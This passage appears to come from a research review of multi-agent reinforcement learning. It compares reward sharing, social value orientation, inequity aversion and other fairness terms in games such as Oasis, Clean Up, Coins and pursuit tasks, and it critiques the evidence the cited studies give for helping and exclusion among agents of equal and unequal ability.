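Two further environments tested whether agents with equal abilities would form lasting teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other each get a reward of 2. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, the agent it chose gets 1, and sitting out gives no reward. There were ten rewarded rounds on average, with four unrewarded steps between them in which agents could signal their choices.

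An agent in this game can gain by betraying its teammate. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob is still choosing Alice, she gets 3 (2 from the new pair and 1 from Bob's wasted choice), compared with 2 for staying. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents paired up and mostly kept the same partner for the whole episode, and drawing groups of different sizes helped them do this. Teams were less stable when Baker instead had every agent put some random weight on every other agent's reward. Baker also reports that higher noise made teams more stable, but the reviewer found this effect less clear and asked for a statistical test.

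Five players can't divide evenly into pairs, so somebody is always left without a partner. This exclusion isn't evidence that the agents learned to shut anyone out.

Oasis, the physics-based world, is a better test of exclusion. Three agents move around a floor with a single food source. Each gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies, after which it waits at the edge for 100 steps. Agents start with 20 health and lose 1 per step. The food supplies between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, enough for two agents but not three. Agents can attack others nearby, taking 5 health from the target.

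The selfish agents died in roughly equal numbers. Among agents trained with σ_max at 1, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a coalition and mostly keeping the third from the food. Baker also used entropy to measure how evenly the deaths were spread. Entropy is 1.10 for an even three-way split and 0.39 for a split of 90%, 5% and 5%. The entropy of the agents' deaths fell during training.

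This is good evidence that one agent was shut out, but weaker evidence that the other two were working together. None of Baker's measures records who attacked whom, or whether an agent ever defended another. Two agents that independently attacked whichever rival was weakest might produce the same pattern. Baker reports that RUSP agents earned more and died less often than selfish ones, but the chair who summed up the paper's reviews thought that rewards and deaths looked the same in every version. Baker also says the coalitions were imperfect, since agents trained from the start as a fixed team of two against one controlled the food more reliably and earned more.

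The weights don't explain which agent was excluded either. All three were selfish and equally able during the test, so the outcome must have depended on starting positions, early fights and other chance events. The unequal death rates are therefore another case of unequal behaviour among agents with the same abilities and weights. An injured agent is temporarily weaker, and Baker asks whether its partner should then switch sides, but doesn't report how often that happened.

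Baker also trained agents in two grid worlds, the apple-harvesting game Harvest and the river-cleaning game Clean Up. In both, RUSP agents earned about as much collective reward as agents trained with earlier methods, while selfish agents did badly. Random weights alone were enough for this, and adding noise made no real difference. It isn't clear why noise matters in the prisoner's dilemma but not in these games.

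Collective reward doesn't show which agents did the work. The reviewer asked whether a few agents in Clean Up specialised in cleaning while the rest ate, and Baker reported no measure of inequality that could answer this. In Harvest, a high collective reward could also come from either restraint or exclusion. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, points out that selfish agents in earlier work on Harvest eventually kept the apples growing by using a beam to remove competitors rather than by holding back.

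### What random weights leave open

Reward sharing was always off during Baker's tests, so they can't show what an agent does for others while it shares their rewards. The agents did help in the sense used here, since each raised the other's return from 0 per round to 2 by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did this with no weight on each other. The paper reports exclusion in Oasis but not protection. Neglect couldn't occur in the tests, since it requires a positive weight. Comparing the agents' behaviour across different weights during training would have filled this gap.

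The other limit is that all the agents had the same abilities, so the results show the effects of reward weights and of information about them, but not of differences in speed or skill. The method would extend easily to such differences, since the program could also draw a random speed for each agent before every episode.

Two of the four reviewers of Baker's paper thought it groundbreaking, while the other two wanted more theory and a better account of earlier research on cooperation. Several objected that Baker compared RUSP only with selfish training. Baker later also tried negative weights, so that some agents gained from others' losses, and found that reputation emerged much more reliably. Agents also generally did better when the program labeled the weights they saw as highly uncertain, even though those weights were exact. Baker gives no figures for either finding.

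### Later sources of uncertainty and reciprocity

Later researchers have mostly kept the variety and uncertainty but applied them to an agent's partners instead of its own reward-sharing weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with randomly drawn rules. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The learners learned to cooperate with each other, but they went back to defecting if the researchers identified the opponent at the start or removed the random opponents. As in Baker's experiments, cooperation depended on agents having to work out from behaviour whom they were playing.

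Weis and colleagues give a less friendly explanation than Baker's. An agent that adapts to its opponent within a game is open to extortion. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms and took a larger share of the reward. The frozen agent could adapt only within a game, while the new one also learned from one game to the next. The unequal rewards therefore came from a difference in the ability to learn, without any reward sharing. When two extortionists met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

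*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also gets its variety from partners, by training a selfish agent among others with different fixed social preferences. Baker's pair of fixed partners is still a useful test. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models trained to play social dilemmas, and one training method produced models that cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector.

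Uncertainty doesn't always help cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) notes that groups of people contribute less to public goods when they are uncertain about the environment. It studies whether reputation and added rewards still support cooperation among learning agents that are unsure how far their interests align. In Baker's experiments, uncertainty was useful because the agents could reduce it by watching each other.

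Another approach is to develop helping partly through training but design the reciprocity by hand. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to have a separate policy for every combination of partners it might help, using weights of 0 or 1. A version of tit-for-tat then chose among these policies during play. This method can handle a circle in which A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, so no agent can repay the one that helped it. Agents using it did better than selfish ones, though they struggled to detect who was cooperating.

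### Unequal weights with one slow agent

Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022) came closest to combining unequal weights with unequal speed, using a different approach from Baker's. In *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they put three agents in a simulated space with three landmarks. An agent earned a reward for being close to any landmark, but one of the three moved slowly and might not reach one before the episode ended. They tried six weight matrices, including symmetric and asymmetric ones, with weights of 0 or 1 that stayed fixed throughout training.

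In the selfish baseline, the fast agents took landmarks for themselves and sometimes pushed the slow agent away from a nearby one. With every weight at 1, a fast agent learned to push the slow one to a landmark before going to its own. All three agents then earned similar amounts, and the fast agents earned less than in the baseline. One or both fast agents still helped the slow agent first when they weighted its reward equally with their own, even though the slow agent weighted only its own reward.

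Hovering appeared when the fast agents had no weight on their own rewards. In one such matrix, both put all their weight on the slow agent's reward. They brought it to a landmark, then either stayed beside it making small adjustments or wandered off. Staying did not lower their training reward, whereas in the foraging example the fast agent gave up food to stay near. The evidence comes from videos, without a measure of how long the agents spent close together.

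Another matrix arranged the weights in a circle. The first fast agent trained only on the second's reward, the second only on the slow agent's, and the slow agent only on the first's. The second fast agent helped the slow one and stayed near it even after it had reached a landmark. Haeri and colleagues expected the first fast agent to push the second to a landmark, but it didn't, and they suggest that it couldn't because the two were equally fast. The slow agent didn't effectively help the first fast agent. All three weights were equal, but the only agent that helped effectively was the one that was faster than the agent whose reward it trained on. This suggests that a speed advantage matters, though this is only one comparison and the agents' positions in the circle also differed.

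Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about weights. First, Haeri and colleagues multiplied the rewards together, each raised to the power of its weight, whereas most researchers add them. Second, their formula sets an agent's own reward to zero unless the agent is within 0.2 of a landmark. A fast agent with a weight of 1 on the slow agent therefore gets nothing until the slow agent is that close to a landmark, however well the fast agent does. This gives the fast agent a much stronger reason to help than a weighted sum would. Haeri and colleagues chose multiplication partly because it worked much better in their experiments, so the same weights might produce less help if the rewards were added.

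They also never trained the three agents at equal speed, so their results show that changing the weights changes what fast agents do for a slow one, but don't show how much of the helping depends on the speed gap. They conclude that fast agents don't help a slow agent at the bottom of a hierarchy, but the slow agent isn't at the bottom in any of the six matrices they describe. The agents also had little to compete over because there was a landmark for each of them. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) makes the same criticism and studies networks of social relations in games where the agents' interests conflict.

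## Social preferences and fairness terms when agents are unequal

Besides weighting particular agents' rewards, researchers have given agents social preferences, which are terms in the training reward that depend on how the whole group is doing. Some terms raise an agent's reward when other agents earn more, and some penalise any gap between its earnings and theirs. The choice between them matters a great deal when one agent can earn far more than another.

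### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation (SVO) to describe how people weigh their own rewards against other people's. For a learning agent, it is an angle, θ, that sets the weights in the training reward:

R_i = cos θ · r_i + sin θ · r̄

Here r̄ is the mean of the other agents' own rewards. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, note that most versions of SVO are weighted sums of this kind. With two agents, tan θ is the same thing as w in the foraging example, where the fast and slow agents earned 6 and 2 if the fast one foraged alone, 5 and 4 if it stayed near, and 3 and 7 if it helped fully. The fast agent's training returns at three angles are:

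| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage alone | **6** | 5.7 | 2 |
| Stay near | 5 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Full help | 3 | **7.1** | **7** |

Hovering is the best policy only between about 27° and 34°.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle as a target instead. Their agents kept their own reward but paid a penalty, with weight k, for missing the target:

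R_i = r_i − k · |θ_target − atan(r̄ / r_i)|

This can lead to different behaviour at the same angle. In the foraging example, atan(r̄ / r_i) is 18° if the fast agent forages alone, 39° if it stays near and 67° if it helps fully. Staying near comes closest to a 45° target, whereas a weighted sum at 45° leads to full help. The fast agent could also hit the target without helping, by stopping once it has earned 2. Both agents then have 2 and the angle is 45°, but the pair earns 4 instead of 8. A target of 0° isn't quite the selfish baseline, because the penalty shrinks when the others earn less.

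### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 equally able agents and drew five at a time to play either HarvestPatch or the river-cleaning game Clean Up. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies for good once agents have eaten all its apples. In both games, an agent could fire a beam that subtracted 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's.

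For each game they trained twelve uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with average angles from 15° to 75° and standard deviations of about 6° to 11°. Equality in the table is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up total | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
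| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The purely altruistic populations earned far more than the other uniform populations, but a few agents collected most of the reward. Altruists can't meet their targets unless some agent eats the apples, because otherwise nobody earns anything. Most agents ended up working for others while a few specialised in eating. All the agents had the same abilities and target, so this is another case of unequal roles among identical agents.

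Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones, and a few rich agents can't inflate a median. The medians were 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so part of the advantage could come from the average angle. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, a wider spread of angles went with higher median returns in HarvestPatch. They found no clear effect of this kind in Clean Up.

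They also looked at how agents behaved in one successful mixed population per game. Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river, more often left the last apple in a patch, and kept further away from other agents. Crowding a patch destroys it, so in HarvestPatch an agent helps others partly by staying away from them.

### Inequity aversion

Inequity aversion penalises differences in reward. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it as a model of people, and Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in 2018. In a group of N agents, the training reward is:

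R_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The parameter α sets the penalty for earning less than others, and β sets the penalty for earning more. Agents rarely earn at the same moment, so the formula compares decaying running totals of their rewards, e. At each step, an agent's total is γλ times its previous value plus its new reward. With the settings Demir and colleagues used, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple counts for half as much after six steps. The penalty therefore depends more on recent rewards than on how much each agent has earned overall.

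The effect is easier to see with two agents and whole-episode returns. An agent that is ahead has a weight of 1 − β on its own reward and β on the other's. If it falls behind, the weights become 1 + α and −α, so it gains when the other agent loses. With α and β both at 0.5, the fast agent in the foraging example starts out weighting both rewards equally, which would normally lead to full help. But full help would leave it with a reward of 3 against the slow agent's 7, for a training return of only 1. Staying near gives it a training return of 4.5, so it does that instead.

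If the fast agent can't help, a large β makes it earn less without benefiting the slow agent. Foraging alone is worth 6 − 4β to the fast agent and stopping at 2 is worth 2, so it stops early once β exceeds 1.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) saw similar problems among agents of equal ability in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating apples. In a harvesting game, where being behind gives an agent a reason to attack those ahead, they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return was −1,935 at the end.

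One reason for the failure in Clean Up is that an agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that has just cleaned, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to pick. Mohamed and colleagues got better results by having each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience and add an estimate of their future earnings. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group with the highest output, 1,530 apples, trained on a term that rewarded agents for others' earnings, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse group collected only about 12% fewer apples.

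### Why raw comparisons can encourage defection

Unequal earning power makes the problem worse, because a gap in rewards no longer shows that anybody has behaved badly. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which player B has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
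| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

B's best outcome, −5, is worse than A's worst, −3, so B is behind whatever happens. When B defects, it gains 1 and lowers A's payoff by 2, which narrows the gap by 3. A penalty of α per point behind raises B's gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. When A defects, the gap widens by 3, so a penalty of β per point ahead lowers A's gain from 1 to 1 − 3β. If β is above 1/3, A always cooperates and B always defects.

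Demir and colleagues found a similar effect in learning agents. In one version of their apple-harvesting game, an apple was worth 1.5 to five agents and 0.5 to the other five. Selfish agents overharvested, and the low earners fired their beams more often than the high earners. With an SVO target of 45°, both types fired equally often, but the high earners were out of the game for longer. The low earners were evidently aiming at the high earners, which narrows the gap in rewards.

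Under inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners took the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind (α = 3). The low earners could do little to reduce that penalty, but standing still did nothing to close the gap, so their inactivity was probably a learning failure rather than a best response.

### Reward ranges, agent-specific weights and local feedback

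The first of three changes that Demir and colleagues made was to compare each agent with its own record. They replaced e with

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, putting each player's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 gives both players 0.67 if they cooperate, so the gap disappears. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. With β above 1, neither gains by defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection remains stable too, because both then have 0.33 and a player that switches to cooperating falls behind. The correction therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that the agents find it.

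The second change was a multiplier, m_i, on each agent's social penalties, so inequity aversion uses m_i α and m_i β, and SVO uses m_i k. Demir and colleagues set the multipliers by hand to hold influential agents to a higher standard. In the harvesting game, however, α was 60 times β, so a larger multiplier mainly increased the penalty for earning less than others, which is a strange way to make a powerful agent more responsible. SVO doesn't have this problem because it has only one penalty.

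Finally, they stopped giving agents access to everyone's rewards. An agent in the harvesting game sees only an 11 × 11 area around itself. It reads the scores of agents within view. For each agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. Information about distant agents can therefore be out of date, though the average age of the estimates soon became low during training.

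Demir and colleagues tested the changes in the harvesting game and in Coins, where a red and a blue agent share a small board. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Each game had one version with unequal rewards and one with unequal actions.

| Game and inequality | Selfish agents | Original fairness terms | All three changes |
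|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, high and low rewards | Took every coin and earned about zero on average | Some cooperation, more with inequity aversion than SVO | More cooperation; under inequity aversion, each took only its own coins |
| Coins, one agent can control which coins appear | Took each other's coins | Better than selfish | Cooperated sooner |
| Harvest, high and low rewards | Overharvested and fired often | Low earners stopped moving or targeted high earners | The targeting disappeared |

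In the fourth version, with five wide-beam agents, the changes also removed the gap between the types, as an earlier section described.

Considering ability alone, extra power didn't always increase an agent's reward. In the second version of Coins, when both agents were selfish, the one that could make only coins of its own colour appear received less reward because the other agent took most of those coins.

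As in the wide-beam game, any of the three changes could have caused these improvements, but local feedback can't explain the gains in Coins, where both agents can see the whole board. The range correction is a less likely reason for the gap closing in the wide-beam game, because the two types had similar reward ranges, though the correction also changed the size of the penalties.

The agents in these games mostly learned restraint. When a powerful agent left another agent's coins alone, this counted as helping because it raised the other agent's return. But neither game let powerful agents use their advantage on a weaker agent's behalf.

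### Rewarding the weakest member

A simpler approach is to give every agent the score of the one that did worst. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022), in *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, tried this with four equally able agents that gathered food in a room. All four received the same score, which was the mean, minimum or maximum of the amounts they collected. The researchers trained the agents with either an evolutionary algorithm or Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

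The "despotic index" measures inequality by ranking the agents by how much food each collected and taking the slope of the resulting line. If four agents collect 40, 30, 20 and 10, the line drops by 10 at each rank, and if they all collect 25, it is flat. The index covers both labour and reward in this game because an agent's work is gathering its own food.

The line was flattest under the minimum score, steeper under the mean, and steepest under the maximum, where evolution produced groups in which one agent had nearly all the food. Scoring by the minimum didn't produce a lower total than scoring by the mean, at least among evolved groups of four identical copies. With Q-learning, groups did better when one policy controlled all four agents than when each agent learned separately. That is a limitation here, because agents learn separately in most experiments on helping.

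*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) added a task in which agents cross an intersection, and the minimum score again spread rewards more evenly. In the foraging task, agents could hand food to each other, a direct form of help, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. The more even rewards in foraging could come from sharing, from agents keeping out of each other's way or from the better foragers slowing down. The paper leaves groups with differing policies to future work.

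Other researchers have built objectives that lie between the total and the minimum. Wei and colleagues use

R_i = (a · r_self^ρ + (1 − a) · r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

which is an ordinary weighted sum at ρ = 1 and approaches the smaller of the two rewards as ρ becomes very negative. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, weight agents according to their expected returns. They argue that training on total reward often produces unequal "leader-follower" relationships. In the usual definition of this kind of fairness, a small gain to an agent with return G counts in proportion to G^(−p). If the fast agent has 6 and the slow one 2, a gain to the slow agent counts three times as much at p = 1 and nine times as much at p = 2.

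The foraging example shows that more concern for the poorer agent can produce less help. The product in the second row corresponds to p = 1, and the minimum is the limit as p grows.

| What both agents train on | Forage alone (6, 2) | Stay near (5, 4) | Full help (3, 7) | Stop at 2 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 | **10** | 4 |
| Product | 12 | 20 | **21** | 4 |
| Minimum | 2 | **4** | 3 | 2 |

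Full help leaves the fast agent poorer than the slow one, so under the minimum the fast agent hovers. The last column shows another weakness of the minimum. If the fast agent can't help, it scores 2 whether it earns 6 or stops at 2, so it has no reason to keep foraging. The minimum neither rewards nor discourages stopping, whereas a strong penalty for being ahead rewards it.

### Matching work to skill

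Equalising work can be wasteful if some agents are much better at it. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, therefore penalise a simulated hospital team for two things. L1 is the Gini index of how many subtasks each agent did, which is 0 when all did the same number. L2 measures poor matching:

L2 = 1 − (total skill of the agents that did the subtasks) / (total skill of the best agent for each subtask)

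The team's reward falls by λ(aL1 + (1 − a)L2), where a sets the balance between L1 and L2, and λ now stands for the overall size of the penalty. Suppose two agents with skills 1 and 0.5 have two subtasks to do. If the better agent does both, L1 is 0.5 and L2 is 0. If they do one each, L1 is 0 and L2 is 0.25. The penalty favours giving both subtasks to the better agent when a is below 1/3, and splitting them when a is above 1/3.

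In the experiments, three agents had to perform steps of resuscitation, such as chest compressions and rescue breaths. Ekpo and colleagues compared a = 0.7 with a = 0, and with an older method that penalises agents for being busier or less busy than average. At λ = 1, the success rates were:

| | a = 0.7 | a = 0 | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agents | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Equally skilled agents | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

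The combined penalty did best when all agents were equally skilled. L2 is always 0 in that case, so the improvement in the second row can't come from better matching. Ekpo and colleagues also call a = 0 the workload-only version, but their formula makes it the skill-only version, so it is unclear what the comparison tested. With a stronger penalty and specialised agents, the older method succeeded 43% of the time and the combined one 11%, but the older method's results varied enormously across the four runs.

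This is one of the few studies here that varied ability, and its results only weakly support skill-based fairness. The agents also trained on a team reward, so the study can't show whether a skilled agent raised a less skilled one's own return. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) replaces the hand-tuned penalty with a constraint that adapts during training. It leaves the problem of matching tasks to skills for future work.

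### Learning how much to share

Agents can learn the weights themselves instead of having researchers choose them. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced LToS, a method that gave each agent two policies. One chose actions to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. The other divided the agent's own reward between the agent and its neighbours to maximise the group's total reward. The shares always added up to 1, so sharing only redistributed reward.

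In a simple test, two agents stood on either side of a goal in the middle of a corridor, with another goal at each end. The middle goal was closer, but only one agent could win it. Selfish agents raced for it and averaged a reward of about 0.5 each, while agents that went to the goals at their own ends each got nearly 1. With LToS, one agent at first gave its entire reward to the other, so the receiver trained on the pair's total and the giver had nothing to gain from the race.

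Yi and colleagues trained 36 traffic lights on a grid to learn how much of their own reward to keep, where each light's reward fell as its queues grew. The lights kept less during busy periods, and those at the edge of the grid kept different amounts from those inside it. Cars waited at 0.58 red lights per intersection, compared with 0.80 under fixed sharing and 0.78 without sharing. The lights differed in location and traffic rather than skill, but this is still a rare example of agents in unequal circumstances learning to keep unequal shares. The results are averages over all cars, so they don't show which lights gave up reward or which gained.

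*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) used a similar design for six equally able agents playing Clean Up in three teams of two. Every 96 episodes, each agent could change how much of its reward it kept, put into its team's pool or put into a pool for all six. Here the sharing policy was optimised for the agent's own reward after sharing, rather than the group's total.

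The agents started with full sharing and learned unequal settings, earning 34.2% more than agents with full sharing. Agents with fixed sharing inside teams earned slightly more still, but less equally. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned settings held fixed. These agents earned the most, and much more equally than the agents that shared within teams. This suggests that the settings themselves were useful, not only the process of adjusting them.

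The settings were less uneven than they sound, because agents drew from each pool in proportion to the fraction of their reward they put in. If agent i contributes a fraction c_i of its reward to a pool, the weight it gains on agent j's reward is c_i c_j / Σc, which equals the weight j gains on i's. Two agents that contribute 0.8 and 0.2 both end up with a weight of 0.84 on their own reward and 0.16 on the other's. The method therefore can't produce one-way sharing. In a larger group, agents can still put different weights on their own rewards, but an agent that contributes nothing receives nothing from the pool, however slow it is.

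### Equal pay or pay adjusted to ability

More equal returns are weak evidence of helping, because the gap also closes when the able agents earn less. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to measure how much the less able agents gain from the fairness term and record what the able agents did for them. The Clean Up experiments come closest to this, since cleaning benefits others directly, but their agents had equal abilities. So far, the evidence that fairness terms even out returns is much stronger than the evidence that they make able agents help less able ones.

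If the aim is helping, equalizing raw rewards has an important advantage, because it gives the fast agent a reason to act whenever the slow one receives less, whatever the cause. Adjusting for ability can remove that reason. Suppose the fast agent has never received more than 6 and the slow one never more than 2, and both reach these maximums when they forage alone. The range-corrected gap is then zero, so the fast agent incurs no penalty for not helping. The penalty appears only after the fast agent happens to help once and the slow agent receives 7, because the slow agent's usual 2 is then low in its range.

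The recorded range is also a poor measure of potential when one agent has always kept another from the food. The excluded agent's recorded maximum will be low, so even a little food will make it look well off. Equal rewards avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate of what each agent could have received.

The argument for adjusting rewards is that agents can behave equally well and still earn different amounts. Demir and colleagues compare equal rewards to a flat tax that takes the same sum from rich and poor, and argue that rewards should depend more on what each agent is able to do. When they didn't, low earners attacked high earners or gave up. Equality can also reduce the group's return, even when the agents are equal. In a game where some agents must take a small loss so that others can escape a room, Mohamed and colleagues got agents to share the losing role by tracking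 who had been ahead in past episodes, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the best possible return.

Equal treatment can also mean equal amounts of food rather than equal reward. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of five agents, under every method those two ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the return. None of the methods learned to divide apples by their value to each agent.

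Adjusting the fairness term for ability seems better when agents compete over the same resource, because it removes a reason to attack whoever earns more. A plain positive weight on the slow agent's reward is more reliable than either kind of fairness term for getting a fast agent to help a slow one. The weight doesn't turn negative when the fast agent falls behind, and the fast agent gains nothing from it by merely earning less.

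## Group hunting with shared and individual rewards

The weight an agent puts on another's reward should matter most in tasks that no agent can do alone. Pursuit games, in which several pursuers try to catch one evader, are a common way to set up such a task. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but a slower one needs teammates to cut off the evader's escape.

Two studies compared hunters that share the reward for a catch with hunters rewarded only for their own catches, and got opposite results. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, found that hunters learned to work together only when they shared rewards. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, found that sharing rewards made hunters hunt worse. In both studies, all the hunters on a team had the same abilities, and speed differed only between hunters and prey, so the results are evidence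 about reward weights.

### Three pursuers and a faster evader

Grupen's experiment first appeared in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2021). Three pursuers chase an evader that moves at a speed of 1.0 and follows a fixed rule. It takes the heading θ with the lowest value of

U(θ) = Σ_i (1/r_i) cos(θ − θ_i)

where r_i is the distance to pursuer i and θ_i is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The evader therefore runs away from the pursuers, and close ones affect it most. With pursuers at equal distances to the east, north and west, it runs due south. This means a pursuer can steer the evader without being able to catch it. The field also wraps around, so an evader that leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite one, and there are no corners to trap it in.

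The pursuers choose only a heading and always move at full speed. A capture earns a reward of 50, and each step without one brings a penalty of 0.1. Each pursuer learned separately over 125,000 episodes, while Grupen gradually lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4. Starting fast lets them make some captures on their own before they need teamwork. In a related experiment, a training method built around this gradual slowing still worked when the pursuers moved at half the evader's speed, while every method Grupen compared it with failed below a speed of 0.8.

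Under individual reward, the selfish baseline, a pursuer received the reward of 50 only if it made the capture itself. Under mutual reward, each pursuer trained on the sum of all three rewards, so every entry in the weight matrix was 1.

Pursuers with mutual reward kept up their capture rate even when their speed dropped to 0.5. Pursuers with individual reward had learned only to chase the evader separately, and their captures fell quickly once their speed was 1.0 or less, where running straight at the evader stops working.

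A simple calculation suggests why. A pursuer that stops chasing to block an escape route gives up its own chance of a capture, q, and raises its teammates' chance by p. If it gives their rewards a weight of w, blocking is worthwhile when wp is greater than q. A selfish pursuer, with w = 0, gains nothing by blocking. But a lone pursuer moving at half the evader's speed almost never succeeds, so q is close to zero and even a small w might be enough. Grupen compared only full sharing with none, so the experiment doesn't show how much sharing the team needed.

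### Who makes the capture

The pursuers shared the reward but didn't make equal numbers of captures. Grupen ran 100 test episodes for each of five training runs and looked at captures made by a single pursuer. At a speed of 1.0, one pursuer made most of them. The other two had settled into supporting roles, steering the evader towards that pursuer. The reward didn't assign any pursuer the role of capturer, and all three had the same abilities and weights, so this is another case of unequal roles among identical agents.

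Under mutual reward, the supporting pursuers have no reason to compete for the capturer's role, because all three receive the same training reward whoever makes the capture. Only their individual rewards, before sharing, are unequal.

Grupen measures how unevenly captures are divided among the pursuers by subtracting the entropy of the actual split from the entropy of an even split. With three pursuers, the difference is 0 if each makes a third of the captures, 0.46 if one makes 80% and the others 10% each, and 1.10 if one makes them all.

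At speeds below 0.9, the shortfall was small again. Grupen attributes this to failure, since pursuers that catch nothing are all equally unsuccessful. But the team kept catching the evader down to a speed of 0.5, so failure can't be the main reason between 0.5 and 0.9. Perhaps slower pursuers took roles based on where they happened to be, so different pursuers made the capture in different episodes.

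Individual reward could also lead to one pursuer making all the captures. Between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6, that pursuer still caught the evader sometimes, while the others never earned a positive reward, gradually stopped chasing and became unable to catch anything. Grupen and colleagues describe the other pursuers' best remaining strategy as hoping that the capturer succeeds. This seems similar to the earlier warehouse example, in which one agent's early success made it harder for the others to learn.

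### What equivariant policies change

Grupen tried to even out captures among the pursuers by constraining their policies, whereas the fairness terms in the previous section changed the reward. A team's policy is equivariant if swapping two pursuers' positions also swaps their actions. The simplest way to guarantee this is to have all the pursuers share one network and its parameters, which Grupen calls Fair-E.

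Captures are provably fair if the pursuers share a policy and both arrangements of their starting positions are equally likely. Swapping the starting positions then swaps everything the pursuers do for the rest of the episode, including who makes the capture, so each pursuer has the same chance of making it.

With Fair-E, the pursuers at speed 1.0 shared the captures much more evenly. But their capture rate dropped steeply at speeds below 0.9, whereas the unconstrained team's did so only at much lower speeds.

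A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but penalises the pursuer when its heading differs from the one a teammate's network would output in the same state. For each teammate, the penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two headings, so it ranges from 0 for identical headings to 2 for opposite ones. The parameter λ sets the penalty's weight.

| Method | Effect on captures |
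|---|---|
| No constraint | High capture rate down to a speed of 0.5, but one pursuer makes most captures at 1.0 |
| Fair-ER, λ from 0.1 to 0.5 | Fairer than no constraint, and the capture rate holds until about 0.7 |
| Fair-ER, λ = 1 | Lower capture rate than Fair-E |
| Fair-E | Even captures, but the capture rate drops steeply below 0.9 |

Increasing fairness with Fair-ER reduced the team's performance little or not at all at pursuer speeds down to 0.8, but the loss grew as speeds fell further. Grupen attributes this to slow pursuers needing roles, which equivariance rules out.

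That explanation seems too strong. Equivariance rules out permanent roles, where the same pursuer is always the capturer, but it still allows roles that depend on position. Under a shared policy, whichever pursuer is nearest could go for the capture while the others block. Grupen notes that running straight at the evader is an equivariant policy, and pursuers on opposite sides would then move in opposite directions. The lower capture rate may therefore mean that roles based on position are hard to learn rather than impossible.

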